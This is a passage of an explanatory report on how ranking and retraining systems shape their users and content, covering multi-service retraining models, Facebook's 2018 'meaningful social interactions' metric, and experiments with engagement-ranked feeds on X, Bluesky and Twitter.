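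*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. If users shift towards services with lower error for them, and each service retrains to reduce the error on its current users, the total error across all users never rises. Except in fragile cases, each group uses a single service in the stable outcomes. This doesn't require anyone to plan ahead or know the groups. With several services, the same short-sighted retraining that drove B away from a single app serves B well.

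The outcome can still be poor because it depends on where everyone starts. Suppose three groups want settings of 0, 1 and 4, and make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users. If one service starts with the first group and a second service starts with the other two, the services settle at 0 and about 1.55. No group would gain by switching, yet the average squared error is 0.74 and the smallest group's is 6.0. Settings of 0.5 and 4 would reduce the average to 0.23 and the smallest group's error to zero. More competition generally helps, but in simulations by Dean and colleagues, splitting a service in two left some groups worse off even though it lowered the total error.

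*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) measures how well each service would work for the whole population, including people who don't use it. If users follow brand loyalty at least half the time and otherwise choose the most accurate service, a service can end up perfect for its loyal users and arbitrarily bad for everyone else. It gets no data from those other people, so it can't learn to serve them, and they have no reason to switch to it. This result is less optimistic than the earlier proof but consistent with it, because the proof counts only the error people get from the service they use. How well a service would work for people who don't use it matters when another service closes and its users have to move, or when someone's needs change.

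The proposed remedy is for a service to query its competitors' models about people it doesn't serve and train partly on the answers. In a simulation with census data from Alabama, this raised one service's accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to 78%, close to that of a model trained on data from everyone.

### Evidence from real services

Field studies test parts of this process. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) reports the closest test, an experiment run in November and December 2025 on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job site. The site had been showing recruiters the candidates most likely to produce a match, and its records showed that users with few matches left more often. For a random half of about 6,000 recruiters, the researchers moved candidates with fewer than three recent messages up the list. Among users whom those recruiters could see,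 the odds of leaving over four weeks were 4.3% lower. The p-value was 0.128, which implies a 95% range from about 10% lower to 1% higher. Many users also appeared to recruiters in the other half, which may have blurred the difference. The result is compatible with a modest effect of service on retention or with none, and the experiment was too short to show whether losing users makes later models worse.

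Kishimoto and colleagues found that people with few matches on a large dating platform were much more likely to be gone the next month, and that the first few matches made the most difference. But people who have already lost interest also get fewer matches, which may explain part of this relationship.

Users can also stop using only part of a service. In interviews for *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), people often stopped using an assistant for the task it had failed at but kept using it for others. An operator that only counts accounts would miss this loss, even though the data for that task would dwindle as the model predicts.

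Data on AI use by language provide some evidence on whether such gaps widen. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's usage data to compare countries. In countries whose main language has little text online, about 10% of working-age people used AI in 2025. After adjusting for income, internet access, electricity and age, the researchers estimated that the figure would have been 2.1 percentage points higher without the language disadvantage. They found no significant change in this gap between 2024 and 2025, but one year of data can't rule out a slow feedback loop. The lower use is consistent with people avoiding a service that works badly for them, though the shortage of text online would exist even if the service lost no users.

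Personalisation weakens the assumption, made for the news app, that everybody gets the same θ. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day holdout experiment with 8.6 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. The updates that the holdout group missed were mainly meant to raise engagement, and they moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones. This is evidence against a general drift towards majority taste. However, the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, which Aridor and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of data about those titles. The study looked at titles rather than groups of viewers, and did not report who cancelled.

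There are signs that users sort themselves among AI services. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 82% of the 170 active chatbot users surveyed had used at least two assistants. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, commonly use several models at once. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the same marketplace, reports that different models attract different kinds of work. These findings are consistent with specialisation, but they don't show that the models diverged because each was retrained on its own users, since companies also design and price their models for different purposes.

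## Facebook's 2018 change to the news feed

In January 2018 Facebook gave its news feed, the scrolling list of posts where users spend most of their time on the service, a new target metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know a good deal about what followed because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed many internal documents in 2021. Unlike the 200 small launches, this case began with one large decision, and the drift came afterwards as publishers and political parties adapted to the metric and Facebook judged later changes by it.

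### Falling comments and posts

During 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less. For years, they had also been writing fewer original posts, such as a paragraph and a photo about a dog that had died. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether, according to Hagey and Horwitz's September 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. The staff never established the cause, but suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from friends.

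Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason in public. GBH's *Facebook Rolls Out New Plan for News Feed* (2018) quotes his argument that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for our well-being. He said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained on behalf of the news feed team that the feed would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and move those up, while publishers and businesses would lose reach.

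The two motives were compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

### How the points worked

Facebook scored each interaction. A like was worth 1 point, and a reaction (an emoji such as "love" or "angry") or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Leaving out the multipliers described below, two posts might compare like this:

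| Post | Likes | Significant comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Political argument | 100 | 60 | 100 + 60 × 30 = 1,900 |

The second post scores higher with fewer than a sixth as many interactions. If the feed ranked posts strictly by these points, a 2% chance of a significant comment would count as much as a 60% chance of a like.

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's October 2021 report for CNN, describes how staff chose the weights in little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. To predict how many new posts extra feedback would produce, staff analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments. They then tested three versions of the weights on a subset of users.

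The surveys showed that people cared more about who responded than how they responded. Facebook therefore multiplied the points by 0.5 for interactions between members of the same group and by 0.3 for those between strangers. If strangers wrote all 60 comments in the example, the comments would be worth 540 points instead of 1,800, and the holiday photo would score higher as long as its likes came from friends.

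However, the definition of "significant" ignored what a comment said. A comment needed only five different words, so a five-word insult earned the same 30 points as five words of sympathy. A share or message could qualify the same way, or by including a photo or video. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told CNN that the note on the weights mentioned no survey questions about the content of posts or comments. From the start, therefore, the metric did not measure the quality of a conversation, even though it was named for that quality.

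The multipliers also protected publishers from this problem less than they might seem to. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) quotes an internal document on how MSI treated public content. A user's own liking for a newspaper article added nothing to its score. The score depended mainly on whether the user might reshare the article and so prompt friends to respond or reshare it again, which Facebook called "downstream MSI". A publisher could thus do well under a friends-first metric by publishing articles that friends would argue about. CBS News reported internal data showing that users were twice as likely to see reshared content as content from pages they had chosen to follow.

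### What improved

The change was mostly a success by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz quotes an internal note from November 2019 that credits MSI with higher revenue and more time looking at the feed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of the service, but the published accounts don't show whether they did.

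Users benefited too. According to one memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz write that the extra weight on reshares and comments outweighed these gains. Nobody had measured the two effects on the same scale, but Facebook's own surveys gave some support to this judgement. In the summer of 2018, data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

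The results also varied by country. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and recommended video instead of MSI alone. The company could evidently adjust the metric within months when the metric reduced its user numbers.

### Publishers and parties adapt

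In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed post entitled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment was long enough to count as significant and every share was plain, the post would have earned 545,000 points before multipliers, or about 164,000 if all the comments and shares came from strangers. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care did poorly by comparison, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

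BuzzFeed had a financial interest in complaining, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's researchers found a similar pattern elsewhere. According to a November 2018 memo, links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites. A publisher looking at its own figures would therefore have seen a reason to provoke people, although the correlation doesn't show that negative comments cause clicks, because shocking news attracts both.

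Political parties described the same incentive. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

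These are examples of adaptation, because the same parties stayed on the platform and changed what they posted. However, the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and a party that has turned negative has a reason to blame Facebook. Politics may also have become harsher for other reasons. The digital security firm Constella Intelligence counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017.

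Some publishers were already exploiting anger before 2018. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2017 report that highly political publishers were especially good at provoking anger, and a 2019 report that the new ranking had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. Most plausibly, MSI increased the rewards for a tactic that already worked and so encouraged more organisations to use it.

The fivefold weight for reactions also predates MSI. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) traces it to 2017. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the emphasis on anger because users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often, so the weight promoted far more affectionate posts than angry ones. This is a fair point about the total effect, but a publisher choosing between two articles compares the points each would earn, and an article that drew angry reactions would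 still beat one that drew the same number of likes. The 30 points for a comment were a larger incentive, and an angry reader could earn them for a post without using the emoji.

### The metric becomes a gate

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, proposed several remedies. In April 2019 one data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later concentrated on downstream MSI. Reducing its role for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

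The team wanted to extend the change to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented this and other proposals to Zuckerberg and described the meeting in an April 2020 memo. She wrote that he was open to testing the approach but didn't think Facebook could apply it broadly. She gave the condition for launching it as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

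MSI began as an approximate measure of whether people were having worthwhile conversations. Two years later, Facebook required evidence that a proposal to improve those conversations wouldn't lower MSI. It was in effect using its target metric as a guardrail against a change meant to protect other values. Facebook's priorities had changed, although no document records a decision to value the metric above its purpose.

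It is stranger because, as Metz reports, the ranking team had concluded by early 2019 that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits, and that ranking public content would work better. The company also acted much more slowly on warnings about divisive content than on the loss of Indian users. It adjusted the feed in several countries within about five months of noticing that loss, but took about a year to make a change based on the proposal on deep reshares, and then mainly for politics and health. This may be partly because daily users are easy to count, while staff had to develop tests for false or hostile content.

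*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 employee presentation entitled "Is Ranking Good?". Its author accepted that usage falls immediately when Facebook switches ranking off, but argued that the many successful experiments had led the company to take the value of ranking on faith. The presentation suggested one effect that such experiments could easily miss. Good ranking hides dull posts, so adding a distant acquaintance as a friend has almost no downside for a user. People collect friends they don't much care about, and then feel less inclined to share anything personal with them. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

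### The company's reply

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, rejected the allegation that the company "systematically and willfully" ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than the problem they address, so declining one doesn't prove indifference. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Another spokesperson told CNN that the shift to meaningful social interactions (MSI) was no "sea change", because the feed had already taken account of likes, comments and shares.

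Stone's point is correct, but he rebuts a stronger claim than the one in the documents, where researchers warned that the ranking made an existing problem worse. Clegg's argument is harder to dismiss, since every ranking rule has drawbacks and an integrity team may underestimate them. To apply it to the April 2020 decision, an outsider would need to know how much the fix would have reduced engagement and how much false or hostile content it would have removed. Neither figure appears in the published accounts.

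### A model of the feed

Germano and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why a feed like this might favour extreme content even if no publisher changes what it produces. In the model, users and news items each have a position on a line, with most of both near the middle. Before clicking, a user can see only which side an item is on. Most users prefer items from their own side, and all users are more likely to click on items near the top of the feed. After clicking, a user may "highlight" the item, meaning like or share it, but only if its position is close to their own.

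The crucial assumption is that people with more extreme views highlight more. In the simplest version of the model's formula, the chance that a user is the kind who highlights at all is

1 − exp(−z²/2)

where z is the user's distance from the centre in standard deviations. That is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. Only 32% of users are more than one standard deviation from the centre, but under this formula they make up about 70% of those willing to highlight.

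The feed then ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's score, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight on highlights. If a fraction μ of an item's readers highlight it, its expected popularity is roughly proportional to

1 + ημ

Suppose 5% of readers highlight a moderate article and 25% highlight an extreme one. When η is 0, the two articles have the same score. When η is 10, their scores are 1.5 and 3.5, so the extreme article moves up the feed. Moderate users then see it and click on it too, which raises its score further. The small group that highlights most therefore influences what everyone reads.

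Raising η increases engagement, measured as clicks plus highlights. In the paper's simulations, raising it from 0 to 100 also increased misinformation (the average distance between the items people read and the truth) from 2.4 to 3.6, and polarisation (the distance between what the two sides read) from 1.8 to 2.8. An operator that cares only about engagement would make η as large as possible, while one that cares only about reducing misinformation and polarisation would set it near zero. The paper proposes a tax on each highlight, which would make a large η less profitable without requiring a regulator to decide which posts are false.

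This result depends on extreme users highlighting more than moderate ones. If both are equally likely to highlight, raising η still increases engagement, but misinformation falls from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3, because most users are near the centre and their highlights promote items there. Germano and colleagues cite a 2015 study of more than 10 million American Facebook users, by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, as evidence that the unequal version fits political news. Shares of political and world news came disproportionately from the two ends of the spectrum, but shares of sport and entertainment did not, so the same metric could be harmful for political content without being harmful for other topics.

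The basic model also places the truth at the centre, so an extreme item is inaccurate by definition. The paper shows that when the truth lies far from the point that divides the two sides, a larger η can bring readers closer to the truth. The polarisation finding is thus more convincing as a description of real politics than the misinformation finding.

The model leaves out two features of the Facebook case. Highlights in the model express agreement, but many of the comments on BuzzFeed's post came from people who hated it, and each comment was worth 30 points. The model's supply of news is also fixed, so it can't represent a change like the Polish party's shift in tone. Both omissions probably make the model underestimate the problem, at least for politics.

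### Did users become more extreme?

Germano and colleagues also looked for effects on people's opinions. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect.

| | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|
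| Surveys | Ipsos, June 2017 to June 2018 | Pew Research Center, six surveys from 2016 to 2019 |
| Exposed group | People who form political opinions using the internet | Facebook users |
| Comparison group | People who don't | Users of other social media |
| Responses | 26,558 | 11,234 |
| Share with non-moderate views before the change | 36% | 19% |
| Estimated effect, in percentage points | +4.6 | +7.2 |
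| Approximate 95% range | 1.3 to 7.9 | 0.6 to 13.9 |

In Italy the effect became clear only from the third month after the launch, which is consistent with a gradual process. Affective polarisation, meaning warmth towards one's own party combined with hostility towards others, rose by 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57. The paper's text gives this as around 0.9 of a standard deviation, but dividing the first figure by the second yields about 0.12, which is a small effect.

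The Italian data have two serious weaknesses. They record whether people used the internet for political information, not whether they used Facebook, although Facebook was by far the country's largest social network. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, two months after the change. Leaving out January to March gives a similar estimate of 5.0 points but wouldn't remove any lasting effect of the campaign on people who followed it online. The measure also counts anyone who answered simply "left" or "right" as non-moderate, so some of the increase may come from people with fairly ordinary views.

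The American surveys identify Facebook users directly and count only "very liberal" and "very conservative" as non-moderate. But the surveys were few and irregularly spaced, and the result is fragile. Without the two surveys from 2016, the estimate is almost the same, at 7.1 points, but the range runs from about −2 to 16. That also leaves only one survey from before the change, which is too few to check whether the groups had been moving in parallel. Before the change, Facebook users were about five points less likely than the comparison group to hold extreme views, after adjusting for their background, so some of the estimated effect is Facebook users catching up with the comparison group. Moderate people leaving Facebook would produce the same pattern without anyone's opinions changing.

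Experiments that altered volunteers' feeds for three months during the 2020 American election found no significant effect on political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months may be too short, and that changing the feed for a few people can't reproduce the effect of changing it for everybody. That is reasonable, particularly since publishers have no reason to adapt when only a small sample sees a different feed. But it means the evidence for an effect on opinions comes from the weaker study designs.

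A study of local party pages has similar limits. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with American local Republican pages rose sharply on Facebook by autumn 2018 but not on Twitter. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones, even though the Democrats posted more. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, considered the algorithm an implausible explanation because MSI had reduced the amount of political parties' content in the feed. But the balance between the parties could still have changed as the total fell, and the comparison with Twitter makes the company's alternative explanation, a divisive election season, somewhat less likely. Overall, there is much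 better evidence that MSI changed what parties and publishers posted and how far it spread than that it changed what users believed.

### The launch and the refusal

Facebook's decision to launch the change in January 2018 was defensible given what it knew. Falling participation was a real problem, and the company had some research on well-being, had surveyed users and had run tests. It also accepted that people would probably spend less time on the service. No short test on a few users could have revealed how publishers would respond once the whole feed changed.

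The preparation was still poor in ways that staff could have recognised. They chose the weights quickly and didn't check what kind of conversation earned the points. Mosseri's announcement promised to keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting, so Facebook knew that some pages would try to manipulate the metric. *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, in The Week, describes a more specific warning. Researchers soon suspected a flaw in the weighting of reactions introduced in 2017, and one predicted a higher ratio of controversial to agreeable content. If that warning came before January 2018, as the account implies, the launch team should have tracked hostile comments from the first day. Launching without such a measure was a mistake, though a smaller one than knowingly launching a harmful metric would have been.

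By April 2020 the company had learned far more from the surveys of summer 2018, the November 2018 memo on negative comments, complaints from parties in several countries, and tests showing that a remedy worked for politics and health. Declining to extend the remedy could still have been right if extending it would have harmed users a lot and helped little. But the condition in Stepanov's memo concerned only the loss of MSI, and the evidence had cast doubt on the value of MSI as a measure. Deciding on that basis was wrong by the standard used here, even if a full comparison of benefits and harms might have led to the same decision.

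### What Facebook changed later

Facebook revised the points several times. It had already cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 staff announced that its value would fall to zero in about two weeks. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises internal research linking posts with many angry reactions to misinformation and low-quality news, and reports that reducing the weight limited the spread of such content. Staff also considered public relations, and the July 2020 proposal mentions consulting the communications department on whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public. In the same revision, Facebook stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

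In February 2021, according to The New York Review of Books, Zuckerberg then announced trials of a less political feed in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia. That August, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering responsible for the feed's ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. The integrity team had made a similar argument before April 2020, but the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 had since put the company under much more pressure.

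Facebook then moved away from the friends-first feed. In July 2022 Zuckerberg told investors that about 15% of what people saw in their feeds was recommended content from accounts they didn't follow, and that he expected the share to more than double by the end of 2023. In January 2025 Meta also relaxed its limits on political content, announcing that Facebook would treat political posts from accounts people follow more like any other post and rank them using signals such as likes and views.

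## Engagement ranking and what people post on X

After Facebook's 2018 change, publishers and political parties complained that the new ranking rewarded harsher posts. Researchers can test for such effects more carefully on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 its users could choose between a "For you" feed, which favours posts that people are likely to respond to, and a "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Outside researchers could therefore compare the two without the company's help. They have learnt a good deal about how engagement ranking affects readers, but much less about how it affects what people post.

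Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that the debate has focused too much on readers. A ranked feed gives some messages more reach than others, and people who post notice what spreads. Over time this changes the posts available to everybody. Clementson calls the feed a "selection environment". The term covers adaptation, where people change what they write, and selection in the narrower sense, where people whose posts suit the ranking gain followers while others give up. The article is a commentary, so its argument relies on other people's data.

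### Switching the ranking on and off

During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly. Cunningham (2023) puts the effect on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of about 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over the previous 40 years.

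Meta was also changing the ranked feed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company made 63 emergency changes around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. In the paper's data, the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed, and the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

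On X, ranking affected some opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users to keep a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change.

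Among the roughly 3,750 people who already used the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these views. The estimate for an index of all the policy and news questions was precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the effect of switching the ranking on. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people follow accounts they discover through the ranked feed and continue to see them after leaving it. Among people who started on the newest-first feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. This comparison covers only 556 people, so the difference is about ten people. The researchers also could not rule out that people who had chosen the newest-first feed react differently from everyone else.

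If the explanation is right, ranking can change who has an audience even when nobody changes what they write. A conservative activist who gains followers through the ranked feed keeps them after they turn that feed off.

The researchers also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed:

| | Newest-first feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 46.5% | 50.2% |
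| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The ranked feed cuts news organisations' share of the feed by more than half, partly because it adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. An editor would see a clear difference between the reach of a plain news report and that of an activist's post.

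In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers tested a more targeted change by moving hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Those who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the other party. This is compatible with the null result from Gauthier and colleagues, because switching between X's two feeds changes many things besides how many hostile posts people see.

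### The weight on replies

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American X users with the values that each user professed. They collected the feeds in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label each post for 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They did not measure "ragebait", meaning posts written to make people angry, although Bonk's August 2026 report on the research was headlined *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*.

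The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the ranking tended to favour ones that went against the user's values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second sample the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Replies may be part of the reason. Users mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues propose this loop as an explanation that still needs a causal test. Their data on replies are also limited, since only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 labelled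 responses, from 149 people, were replies.

This weight is the easiest of X's decisions to question. Facebook had given a significant comment 30 times the weight of a like, and the press described the consequences in detail in 2021. X's code, published in 2023, nevertheless included a similar weight for replies. Bonk reports that X's former head of product said angry replies drove ragebait and that the company changed its reply predictor in July 2026. Outsiders don't know what tests X had run or when its staff recognised the problem. But after the 2021 coverage, it would have been a mistake for any operator to give replies so much weight without checking how many were hostile.

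### An experiment that tracked posting

Researchers also tested engagement ranking on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed the newest posts first, and the third reduced the influence of toxic posts and very frequent posters.

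The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Participants who used it also thought their own side was more hostile to the other party. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

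The result on posting is some evidence against the idea that ranking changes what people write, but the experiment tested only whether people copy the outrage they see, not whether they produce more when it brings them a larger audience. Bluesky had over five million registered users in February 2024 and shows them a newest-first feed by default, so the study changed the feeds of at most about one registered user in 2,500. Participants who saw more outrage could have imitated it, but they would have received hardly any extra likes, because almost none of their own readers had the engagement feed.

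Two other features of this experiment make a change in posting hard to detect. The supplement to its paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, shows that participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. This would have reduced any difference in how active the experiment's groups were. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic content, because small groups post most of the extreme content and account for most of the engagement with it. If ranking mainly influences those small groups, an average over 2,000 ordinary users would barely change.

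### Why reader experiments miss the supply

Let Y(f, s) stand for what a reader sees or believes when using feed f while the available posts are s. On a platform that has ranked posts for years, people have written the available posts, s_R, with ranking in mind. An experiment that moves a few readers to a newest-first feed measures

Y(ranked, s_R) − Y(newest first, s_R)

The full effect of ranking would compare this platform with one that had never ranked anything, where people would have written different posts, s_N:

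Y(ranked, s_R) − Y(newest first, s_N)

The experiment does not measure the difference between the two, Y(newest first, s_R) − Y(newest first, s_N), which is the effect on a reader when everyone else writes for a ranked feed. Both groups choose from the same posts, so any change in those posts affects both groups and drops out of the comparison.

For example, suppose that 10% of posts on a new platform express outrage and that ranking doubles the share readers see. In an experiment in the first month, outrage makes up 20% of the ranked feed and 10% of the newest-first feed. Over the next two years, people learn that outrage spreads and post more of it, until it makes up 15% of all posts. In a second experiment, the shares are 30% and 15%. Ranking still appears to double the share, and the increase from 10% to 15% in the newest-first feed looks unrelated to ranking. But readers of the ranked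 feed now see three times as much outrage as they would on a platform that had never used ranking, where the share would have stayed at 10%.

This may have made a newest-first feed on Facebook in 2020 look worse than it would have on a platform that had never ranked posts. squidgetx (2023), in *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, notes that ranking removes the penalty for posting in bulk because the feed hides dull posts, so anyone who switches ranking off sees them all. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* likewise says that the posts on Facebook only work well in a ranked feed. Munger, a political scientist, also points out that even such a large experiment could not vary the platform's history.

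By contrast, most Bluesky users had a newest-first feed, so the engagement feed selected from posts that people had written largely for readers without engagement ranking. If writers adapt to ranking, outrage would eventually rise by more than the 37% and 80% increases in the experiment.

Cunningham's rough guess is that social media's total effect on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the 2020 experiments would detect, because they changed each participant's feed only briefly and didn't change the feeds of their friends and family. Cunningham still doubts that social media is the main cause, because American polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

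### Learning from likes

The best direct evidence on people who post comes from Twitter. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about an airline passenger who was forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish.

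They then tested whether extra likes and shares for a user's outrage on one day predicted more outrage on the next. They adjusted for the user's follower count, volume of tweets and outrage over the past week, and for the feedback on their other tweets. Doubling the feedback for outrage predicted 2% to 3% more of it on the user's next day of tweeting. For someone who writes one outraged tweet a day, that would mean an extra one every five to seven weeks if the feedback stayed at the higher level.

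The Twitter data are observational, but positive feedback also increased later outrage in two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 240 participants in total. The effect on Twitter was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. Learning theory predicts this, since people adjust most at the beginning. It also suggests that an operator may find little adaptation among long-standing users, because most of it has already happened.

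Brady and colleagues measured how people responded to likes, whatever produced them, and people can learn from likes on a newest-first feed too. Ranking adds to this learning if it increases the likes that outrage gets. If ranking doubles those likes, and 1% of a poster's readers switch to a newest-first feed, the likes on an outraged post fall by about 0.5%. At the rate in the Twitter data, the poster's outrage would then fall by roughly a hundredth of one per cent, which no experiment could detect. If all the readers switched, the likes would halve and the poster's outrage would fall by around 2% to 3%.

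People also copy what seems normal around them. Brady and colleagues found that users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is common, responded less to likes when deciding whether to express it. Outrage could therefore spread to people who never received many likes for it. But in the Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement feed misjudged what others found acceptable. Kellogg Insight reports that they thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was, perhaps because such posts start visible fights. That belief would discourage copying. However, Northwestern University's press release quotes the lead researcher as saying the opposite, so the direction of the error is unclear.

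For people who post professionally, there are more models than measurements. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat users, creators and the recommender as parts of one loop. A creator's state x, such as the topics and style they favour, changes in response to what the recommender shows, y:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, yₜ)

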